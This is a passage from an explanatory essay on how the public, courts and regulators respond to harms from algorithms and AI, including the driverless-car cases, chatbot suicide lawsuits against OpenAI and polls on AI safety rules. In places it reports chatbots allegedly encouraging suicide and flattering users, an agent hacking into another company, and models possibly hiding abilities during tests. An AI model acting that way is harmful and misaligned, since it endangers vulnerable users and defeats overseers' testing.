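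After news of a failure, people also think further errors are less likely if a human oversees the algorithm. Participants in a study by Longoni and colleagues read that one state's algorithm had miscalculated disability benefits. They then rated the likelihood of errors by another state's algorithm at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 if a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help. However, an official who reviews hundreds of cases a day might not actually catch the errors.

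In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on such remedies. The average effect was small (0.23), about the same size as the average aversion that Zehnle's team found, but the two figures come from different experiments, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best (0.55). Capogrosso and colleagues suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or presenting the task as more objective.

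Information alone won't persuade everyone. In the surveys behind *In Praise of Computation*, about half the people favoured a human and about half an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

These remedies can also work when the algorithm is bad. A "learning" label, a popularity figure or a two-point adjustment could persuade people to rely on a system that makes worse decisions than they do, removing a reluctance that had protected them. An employer or government that wants to overcome algorithm aversion should first check that its algorithm makes better decisions than the people it would replace.

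## How courts and regulators respond to real harm

Judges, juries and regulators can turn a harsh reaction to a machine into damages, fines or a ban. They must follow rules meant to restrain such reactions, so their decisions are in some ways a better test of this harshness than answers to an online survey. But real cases usually differ in more than one detail. A company may have hidden evidence, or the victim may have contributed to the harm, and either can affect the outcome as much as the machine's involvement.

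### Judges and the driverless taxi

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, ran two vignette experiments with 967 trial judges, nearly all of them American. The judges read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building fooled either a human driver's eyes or a driverless car's sensors. The same company operated both kinds of taxi, and the judges learned that the two had similar accident rates. So neither a dislike of companies nor a worse safety record can explain any difference in their answers.

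In the first experiment, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had just glanced at her phone. The 531 judges divided the fault between her and the taxi, assigning the taxi an average of 52% when it was driverless and 43% when a human drove it.

That nine-point difference can decide a case, because in the three states where these judges worked, an injured person who is more at fault than the defendant gets nothing. If the pedestrian's losses are $10,000, a judge who puts 52% of the fault on the taxi awards her $5,200, and one who puts 43% on it awards her nothing. Two thirds of the judges put at least half the fault on the driverless taxi, but only 51% did so for the human driver. By these figures, about one pedestrian in six would receive compensation only because the taxi was driverless.

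The human driver's name may also have mattered. In Minnesota and Texas, judges put an average of 39% of the fault on a driver called Brad, 43% on DeShawn and 47% on Bonnie, compared with 52% on the driverless taxi. The taxi's share was significantly higher than either man's, but not significantly higher than Bonnie's. Fewer than 100 judges saw each name, and the differences among the three human drivers were not significant. Still, some of the gap between the driverless taxi and the human drivers may come from leniency towards men who drive taxis.

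There is also a defensible reason to put more fault on the driverless taxi. Glare can briefly blind any driver, but a team of engineers had months to prepare the car for it and may have tested it badly. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that judges might reasonably treat the two differently.

The result of the second experiment is harder to defend this way, because the taxi company had already accepted full liability. The pedestrian had a severe concussion and lasting memory problems, and the two sides had settled her medical bills and lost wages. The judges only had to decide how much to award her for pain and suffering, which should depend on her injuries.

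| Award for pain and suffering | Driverless taxi | Human-driven taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 9 | 21 |
| Judges who awarded $1 million or more | 23 | 15 |

The difference was statistically significant in an analysis that reduced the influence of the largest awards. But the judges' median award was the same in both groups. The machine made a difference mostly at the extremes, and only the difference in zero awards was significant by itself.

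The judges' politics also seem to have affected their awards. Judges who identified as Republicans awarded an average of $365,000 against the driverless taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one. For Democrats, the averages were $430,000 and $409,000. Only 86 Republicans and 135 Democrats answered, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

Some judges may have imagined that the driverless taxi hit the woman faster, since human drivers often brake at the last moment. Others may have used the compensation to punish the company. Rachlinski and Wistrich think bias is the best explanation overall. Their result resembles Liu and Du's finding that people judge a crash as more severe when automation causes it, and it suggests that legal training does not remove this reaction.

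They see the same attitude in Germany, which doubled the maximum liability for deaths and injuries when it legalised automated vehicles. That inference is weaker, because a legislature might raise the limit if it expects victims to have trouble proving who was at fault when software was driving, even if it considers the injuries no worse.

### Careless driver or defective machine

Someone who sues a human driver usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the driver took less care than a reasonable person would have and thereby caused the injury. A driver who took reasonable care therefore owes nothing, even if the crash was severe.

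Someone harmed by a machine can often sue its maker under product liability law. Under strict product liability, the victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The defect can be an error in making a particular item, a flaw in the design of the whole product line, or a missing warning. American courts usually decide whether a design is defective by considering what safety an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a practical alternative would have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost.

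If a human had been driving the taxi when glare blinded it, a negligence case would depend on whether a careful person would have slowed down. A product case against the company would focus on the taxi's sensors. The pedestrian's lawyers might argue that a second type of sensor, unaffected by glare, would have detected her and cost little. The company might answer that no available sensor would have worked.

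Under strict liability, an injury isn't enough to prove a defect, even though the rule looks like a legal version of judging machines by their outcomes. Proving a defect in software may require engineers, internal records and years of argument, whereas a jury can decide from everyday experience whether a driver was careless. A victim with a small injury may therefore find it easier to sue a careless motorist than to bring a claim about software.

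Courts applied strict liability to exploding bottles and faulty power tools long before they heard cases about driverless cars, so the rule need not reflect hostility to machines. A common justification is that the manufacturer is best placed to find the defect, and can insure against the cost and spread it over all its customers.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi. The driver fled. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but still hit her, and came to a stop. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered towards the kerb to get out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath the car. She survived with serious injuries.

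The police searched for the human driver's car but announced no arrest in the months after the crash. Cruise faced consequences for more than a year.

| Consequence for Cruise | What it responded to |
|---|---|
| California suspends its driverless permits, October 2023 | Danger to the public and misleading information |
| Recall of 950 cars to change the software, November 2023 | The dragging |
| Settlement with the woman, reportedly $8 million to $12 million | Her injuries |
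| $112,500 penalty from the state's utilities regulator, 2024 | Withheld information |
| $1.5 million penalty from the federal road safety agency, 2024 | Incomplete crash reports |
| $500,000 criminal fine, 2024 | A false report to federal investigators |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles let Cruise keep driving for three weeks after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her. Officials knew about the collision almost at once, but the department said that Cruise had not shown them the part of the video with the dragging. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate thought that staff had tried to play the whole video, that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that the staff had then failed to mention the dragging.

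The suspension is mixed evidence about how regulators react to machines, because the department learned about the dragging at the same time as it learned that Cruise had not disclosed it. The three later penalties are clearer, because all three were for what Cruise had reported or left out. A company whose human driver had dragged the woman could have faced similar penalties for lying to investigators.

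The comparison with the fleeing driver also doesn't show how severely a court would have treated a human. Both Cruise and the driver concealed something, but the authorities knew where to find Cruise. The driver went unpunished because they were never caught.

Suspending every Cruise car also made sense for safety, because the whole fleet ran similar software. California did not suspend Waymo's cars, which kept driving in the same city. The regulator distinguished between the two companies, whereas people in Longoni's experiments judged one state's algorithm by the failure of another state's.

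Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. The crash clearly damaged the company, but the business was losing billions and might have closed anyway.

### What the safety figures can settle

A regulator deciding whether to allow robotaxis has much better data than it had in 2023. The insurance institute's finding of 68% fewer crashes per mile is useful because it does not come from Waymo. Waymo's own researchers reported a larger advantage in some categories. They estimated that over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same cities.

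Critics object that when Waymo studies its own safety, it chooses the comparison. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so researchers have to estimate the number, and a high estimate makes the robotaxis look better. Waymo also selects the cities and routes where its cars drive. These problems affect the size of the robotaxis' safety advantage, but they would have to be severe to eliminate it.

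Deaths are much harder to judge. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles driven. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, so at the national rate one would expect:

127 million × 1.2 ÷ 100 million ≈ 1.5 deaths

If deaths occur independently, a fleet as dangerous as the average car would have about a one in five chance of driving that far without killing anyone. A record without deaths over that distance would therefore be weak evidence that the cars prevent deaths. The three fatal crashes that Reyes Law counted are also weak evidence that the cars are dangerous, because a Waymo may not have caused any of them.

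Overall safety figures matter less in court, because a car that prevents many crashes can still have a defect that causes one. Rachlinski and Wistrich expect companies' lawyers to argue that their clients deserve credit for removing human error, but they cite earlier research suggesting that judges are reluctant to excuse a defendant because its safety decision was cost-effective. A court can make a robotaxi operator pay for a particular death even if a regulator allowed the robotaxis because they save lives overall.

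### A jury divides the fault

Tesla's Autopilot does part of the driving, but a person must still watch the road. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

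In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was:

33% × $129 million ≈ $43 million

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and discourage others, bringing the total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the families earlier and was not a defendant.

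The division of fault fits the experiments in which people blame the human more than the machine after both make a mistake. The amount awarded does not contradict those experiments, because punitive damages are based on a company's conduct. The families' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and had withheld data from the crash. Jurors who accepted these claims may have been angry with Tesla's managers, much as Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a negligent developer.

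Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also pointed out that McGee had accepted responsibility. McGee testified that he had trusted the system to brake for an obstacle. After the verdict, Tesla said it would appeal.

The victims had not chosen Autopilot, so the crash involved an imposed risk as well as a machine's failure. A jury might have been less generous to McGee if he had been injured himself, because he chose to look for his phone. We can't tell from the verdict how much each factor influenced the jury.

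### The British standard

Britain tried to settle some of these questions before the crashes happened. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 introduced the benchmark that British surveys have used, a careful and competent driver, and it also requires the government's safety principles to aim for safer roads overall. The benchmark resembles a negligence standard, since British law already defines careless driving by comparison with such a driver. Parliament therefore holds machines to roughly the standard it expects of people, although few people meet it all the time.

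Under the Act, the person in the driver's seat is also generally not criminally responsible for how an authorised car drives while it is driving itself. A company takes on that responsibility. This would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot requires a driver to supervise it. But the Act restricts marketing that could lead drivers to think a car that needs supervision can drive itself, and such marketing was part of the complaint against Tesla.

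Another part of the Act makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information. After Cruise, this offence is easy to justify even if a crash is no worse when a machine causes it, because officials can't compare a self-driving car with a careful driver if the car's maker decides which crashes they hear about. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so British courts have yet to show how strictly they will apply it.

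### Suicide after chatbot conversations

Suicide is the hardest case for comparing self-inflicted and machine-caused harm, because the person who dies also performs the act. Courts have traditionally held that suicide breaks the chain of causation, so people who contributed earlier are not liable. They make exceptions, for example when a hospital or prison had a duty to protect someone in its care.

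In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, brought the first such case against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), his parents said the chatbot had isolated him from the people who loved him and become his suicide coach.

In court that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and attributed it in part to Raine's misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited them from using the product for self-harm or evading its safeguards. The company also said that Raine had long had suicidal thoughts and that the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

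The terms-of-use argument is the weaker part of this defence. Under American product law, manufacturers are generally expected to guard against misuse they can foresee. Carmakers, for example, must design for crashes even though nobody is supposed to crash a car. A company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some will be suicidal and some will be teenagers who never asked their parents for permission.

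The company's argument about causation is stronger. A family has to show that a different response from the chatbot would probably have changed the outcome, which is difficult if the person was already planning to die. The repeated referrals also help the company, but how much they help depends on what else the chatbot wrote. Similarly, a teacher who gives a distressed pupil a helpline number and then encourages the pupil's despair has not done enough.

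Another case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED that the chatbot had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*). According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the family alleges that the chatbot romanticised death and failed to end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. The family still has to prove these allegations.

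The father also said the family had thought the boy was safe, and that he would never have used ChatGPT if he had known of a risk. This is a complaint about consent, because Mathias chose to use a chatbot for schoolwork and photo captions but, in Sunstein's terms, lacked the information that would have made the danger voluntary. A warning might have helped, though it would do less for someone who already relies on the chatbot for comfort.

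A person who encourages a suicide can face a harsher penalty than OpenAI faces in its civil cases. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend, by text message and telephone, to kill himself, and she went to prison. The civil cases against OpenAI can lead only to damages and court orders. Carter also knew what she was doing, whereas it is unclear that a chatbot intends anything, so the families have to look for fault in its design and in the company's decisions.

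### Product or service

The families mostly claim negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. If the courts agree, product liability would not apply, and the families would have to prove that the company was careless. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer in the litigation, told the Focal that the companies had deliberately put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. The families treat this as a design defect.

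There are reasonable arguments both for and against treating ChatGPT as a product. Like a car, it reaches millions of people in much the same form, and a company can test and change it before release. But the harm comes through words, and courts have usually been unwilling to call the ideas in a book or a film a defective product. For example, a publisher does not have to prove that a novel was safe if a reader copies a crime from it.

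In an earlier case against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Under this approach, a family could bring a product liability claim over missing age checks or a system that never ends a conversation, but not simply over what a chatbot wrote.

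The distinction between expression and design may be hard to apply. If developers train a chatbot to agree with its users, its agreement with a despairing teenager is both an expression and the result of a design choice. Lawyers also disagree about how much the judge decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the ruling left open whether the chatbot was a product, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

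Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered its chatbot's output. The judge did not accept this at that early stage and let most of the claims continue. AI companies may also rely on Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The families' lawyers reply that features such as a chatbot's human manner and memory of earlier conversations are the company's own work.

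In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve product liability cases against OpenAI so that one judge could handle the questions they share, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, and whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central dispute.

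Some related cases involve victims who had not chosen to use the chatbot. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The decision was about whether the case should wait for similar ones in state courts, so it does not mean that the judge thought OpenAI was to blame.

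Another plaintiff says that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. The people he attacked had accepted no risk from ChatGPT, which strengthens their moral complaint. But the company's legal responsibility is harder to prove because someone else deliberately committed the crime.

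### The states sue over what OpenAI said

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts, as Florida had done in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of deception. The states allege that it presented its products as safe, especially to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them.

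This charge avoids some of the difficulties the families face. A state that sues under its consumer protection law mainly tries to show that the company misled the public, so it may not need to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, in which case the user's own act matters much less. As with Cruise's penalties, the complaint is only partly about the harm, because it also concerns what the company told people.

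The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of making its chatbots flattering and human-like to keep people using them. Iowa brings a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an OpenAI agent hacked into another AI company in an incident discovered in July. The company can't easily blame user misuse for misalignment like that.

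OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people are better than many competitors' (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The states' examples may all predate this version, but the states doubt that it is safer. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, said in October that some of the protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults.

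These suits are an imperfect measure of public anger. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and far fewer states joined than the 42 whose attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Meta litigation also shows that a company can face such claims without having built an autonomous machine. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the accusations against OpenAI resemble those against Meta, including the charge that the company designed its products to make young people dependent on them.

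## Support for AI safety measures

A rule meant to prevent an injury needs support before the injury happens, whereas lawsuits mostly come afterward. People might accept stricter rules for dangers to others than for dangers people choose for themselves. Attitudes to smoking and drinking mostly fit this idea, but attitudes to motorcycle helmets don't. A further question for AI is whether people want different rules depending on what they think will cause the harm.

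### Harming oneself and harming others

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to other people, not for the adult's own good. He opposed banning the sale of alcohol, but thought the law could fairly punish a man for getting drunk again if a court had already convicted him of drunken violence. Mill did not count harm to others if they had given "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent", so his distinction is close to the one between voluntary and imposed risk.

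In a 2011 Gallup poll, 59% of Americans wanted to ban smoking in all public places, but only about a fifth wanted to make smoking illegal. Concern for bystanders could explain the difference, but a total ban is also much harsher, since a public ban still lets people smoke at home. On alcohol, Thomas Greenfield and colleagues found in a 2010 American survey that people who had suffered from someone else's drinking tended to support stricter controls. They may also drink less themselves, so the controls would affect them less.

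In a federal survey in 2000, about four in five Americans favoured compulsory motorcycle helmets. Helmets mainly protect the rider, so Mill's principle suggests that people should oppose a law requiring them. Riders' groups had made this argument in the 1970s, and many American states repealed their laws or limited them to young riders. Most of the people who favoured compulsory helmets don't ride motorcycles, so the rule wouldn't burden them. Some may also have thought that the public pays when a rider is badly hurt, an argument that federal judges accepted in a Massachusetts case in 1972.

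Most proposed safety measures for advanced AI protect people who may never have used the product, so on Mill's account they should be fairly easy to support. For example, a rule that makes a company test whether its model could help someone build a weapon is similar to a limit on factory fumes. A rule that limits what an adult may ask a chatbot about their own health is more like a helmet law, which protects the person it restricts.

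### What Americans want done about AI

AI safety measures have wide support. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). On the pace of AI development, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China.

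Other pollsters asked about particular policies. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers a survey from August 2026, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a national poll of adults published that September. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults.

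| Poll | Policy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Slow, heavily regulated development | Nearly three quarters |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two thirds |
| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development, over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation | 62% of Democrats, 57% of Republicans |
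| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards for companies, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slow down | 47% |

A pause got twice as much support in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey as stopping did in the Quinnipiac poll, and much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were asked. Bryson Gillette's respondents rated each policy separately, so one person could support both a pause and slow development. Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick one of four options, and many who would accept a halt may have preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

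These majorities may want rules for reasons other than having the risk imposed on them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a reason to want outside standards even for a product people choose freely. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Five qualities, only some of which concern danger, predicted very accurately which uses people found acceptable: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness, and whether the use made anyone less accountable.

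### Does it matter who or what causes the harm?

Different causes of harm seem to require different rules. If the main danger is misuse, a government might require companies to verify their customers' identities and block dangerous requests. If it is misalignment, limits on how much an AI system may do without supervision would be more useful. If it is accidents, a government might require testing and recalls.

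In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Most people in both groups must have supported independent safety standards, because only 14% of the whole sample didn't. Even if all 14% had been in the group more concerned about misuse, 73% of that group (38 of its 52 points) would have supported standards. The same calculation gives at least 58% for the group more concerned about AI agents. The two groups may still have differed in how many supported the standards, or in which other rules they wanted.

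Bryson Gillette's respondents rated several dangers as reasons not to develop AI that performs as well as human experts. The shares who thought each one a good reason were almost the same:

- AI systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways: 64%
- a massive concentration of wealth and power: 63%
- military surveillance and automated weapons: 61%
- mass unemployment: 61%

People seemed to consider misalignment about as good a reason for AI safety measures as what people might do with AI. But everyone rated every danger on the list, and some may have given them all the same answer without thinking much about the differences.

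None of these polls varied the source of a harm and then measured support for a rule. An experiment could do this by having three groups read about the same number of deaths, caused by a terrorist using AI in the first group, a software fault in the second and an AI with its own aims in the third. Everyone would then rate the same list of policies. The bank-hacking experiments suggest that people would shift blame from the terrorist to the AI, but people's views on blame often differ from their views on rules.

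### An assistant called Corion

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on a related question, with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about a fictional office assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion could switch itself on, and it once stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the sentient version, it had moods and took intense pleasure in a cool breeze. Other participants read that it could do none of this.

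All participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be and how strongly they supported bans on advanced AI. In the last two experiments, Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of autonomy on support for bans | Effect of sentience on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
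| 1 | 254 | Higher | No clear change | – | – |
| 2 | 256 | – | – | Higher | Higher |
| 3 | 741 | Higher | No clear change | No clear change | Lower |
| 4 | 1,451 | Higher | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Describing Corion as autonomous made AI seem more harmful in each experiment, but the effect was small: 0.28 standard deviations in the first and about 0.1 in the last (converted from the published test results). The results for sentience conflict, so they don't support any conclusion about bans.

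The experiments are only weak evidence that people who feel more threatened by autonomous AI don't want stricter rules. People who saw more harm in AI did tend to support bans, with correlations of about 0.5. If that link is causal, a rise of 0.28 in perceived harm should increase support for bans by about 0.14. The first experiment found a similar increase of 0.12, but with 254 people, that is too small to distinguish from chance.

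The questions about bans also had little to do with Corion. One was about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", and another was about a ban on developing sentient AI. A participant who wanted companies to test autonomous assistants more carefully had no way to say so. Corion's autonomy was also harmless, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people would react to an AI system that had used its autonomy to hurt someone.

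### The same catastrophe with a different cause

Few British adults name AI when asked what is most likely to cause human extinction. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next hundred years. It estimated that 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or similar weapons, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. In an earlier YouGov poll that offered a list of causes, 17% picked AI. These answers predate much of the recent public debate about AI. They are also only about likelihood, and a person could think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still consider it worse than a war that killed as many people.

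In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British participants to compare how bad it would be to have no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, or one that kills everyone. Only 23% of those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order saw a bigger difference between the last two than between the first two. The rest apparently cared most about the number of deaths, since the second outcome kills 80% of humanity and the third only another 20%.

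Siegrist and Sütterlin found that people judge the same damage more negatively when humans cause it than when nature does, though the cause should make little difference if deaths are what matter. Schubert and colleagues varied the victims, the kind of harm and the future that humanity would lose, but did not compare causes. Researchers could repeat their question with an asteroid, a nuclear war and an AI system, each killing 80% of people, and ask how much governments should spend on preventing each. The answers would show whether people see an AI catastrophe as more like a war or an asteroid.

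### What a numerical limit would require

Most people want AI to be safer, but few of the policies in these polls specify how safe. A numerical limit would need to define the severity of the harm, its maximum probability and the time period, such as at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that kills a million people. It would also need to define whether it covers one system, one company or the whole industry, because ten companies that are each just within a per-company limit together create about ten times the risk.

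The limit also needs to be tied to things that engineers can measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes how this could work. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a matching level of effectiveness, and the company must show why this keeps the remaining risk below the limit. If the company can't show this, it pauses development or release.

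Engineers already use such standards elsewhere. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) gives the example of safety integrity levels, which specify how often a safeguard may fail when needed. At the strictest level, it may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times. Suppose that one person a year tries to use an AI system to start a deadly epidemic, and that society would tolerate one success every 10,000 years. The system's safeguards could then fail at most once in 10,000 attempts. With 100 attempts a year, they could fail at most once in a million, which is ten times stricter than the scale's strictest limit. Real attackers would make this target even harder to meet, because they can learn from each failed attempt.

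Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, the documents that explain how each company plans to manage catastrophic risks. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, although a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework describes.

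Part of the case for AI safety measures is technical. A car company can learn from thousands of crashes, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen. New abilities can also appear suddenly, and a model might hide them during tests.

Companies also have an interest in staying vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a precise promise is easier to break than a loose one. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any of them appearing reckless. Even a company that states no number implicitly decides how much risk to accept when it chooses its safeguards, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

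### Who should set the limit

Khlaaf and West argue that society should decide which risks to accept. They draw on Starr's later writing, in which he argued that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave that decision to others. Starr regarded technical experts in decision-making positions as a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and West think that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over the decision, and they are especially worried about military uses of AI.

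This argument doesn't depend on Starr's disputed ratio of 1,000. His work is still an odd source of support for it, because in 1969 he inferred what society accepts without asking people.

Khlaaf and West also describe two ways in which a society can count harm. Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of dying, while societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. They quote Starr's proposed upper limit for nuclear power, an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is also the British regulator's limit for the public. In a world of 8 billion people, two very different technologies would just meet it:

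one that kills 800,000 people every year: 800,000 ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 10,000

one with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone: 1 in 10,000

The second technology would have about a 1% chance of ending humanity within a century, so a limit on individual risk alone can't be enough for AI. Even this lax limit may be lower than the risk some experts expect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The survey question had no deadline, and the answers are opinions rather than measurements.

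The main practical objection to a legal limit of one in a million is that nobody can yet show whether a model meets it. Khlaaf and West could reply that safety-critical industries expect developers to provide evidence that a system is acceptably safe before anyone relies on it. For the most powerful models, though, enforcing that rule strictly might amount to a ban until the science improves, and only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop development.

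Khlaaf and West also call the existential risks of AI speculative and say that companies use them to justify racing ahead. But people who take those risks seriously have even more reason to object to companies setting the limit. The public also seems to want someone other than companies to decide. When Bryson Gillette's team asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, the most popular answers were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by AI companies. People would give scientists a larger role than Starr thought a democracy should.

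### The dispute over consent

The moral case for such limits often starts from consent. A few companies are building systems that some of their own leaders say could kill everyone, and nobody can avoid that danger by refusing to use a chatbot. It resembles the danger from the explosives in the neighbour's garden, except that people can't escape it by leaving home.

The best reply is that requiring everyone's consent would also have ruled out roads and electricity. In a democracy, elected governments decide for people who disagree, and a company that follows the law has permission of a kind. This answers the demand for unanimous consent, but a government can only give meaningful permission if it has examined the risk, and its voters can't give permission for people in other countries. Under Hansson's test, the companies would also have to show that the people they endanger share fairly in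 the benefits.

Opponents of delay argue that delay imposes harm too. Someone who dies of cancer a year before AI helps to find a cure never agreed to wait. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% of people thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, and that a one-year delay postpones this by a year. The delay would cost 6 million lives. Counting only people now alive, it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than:

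6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075%

That threshold is easy to meet if a year of safety research makes a catastrophe less likely, and impossible to meet if the year is wasted. So people who agree about consent can still disagree about a pause, because they disagree about what researchers and governments would do with the time.

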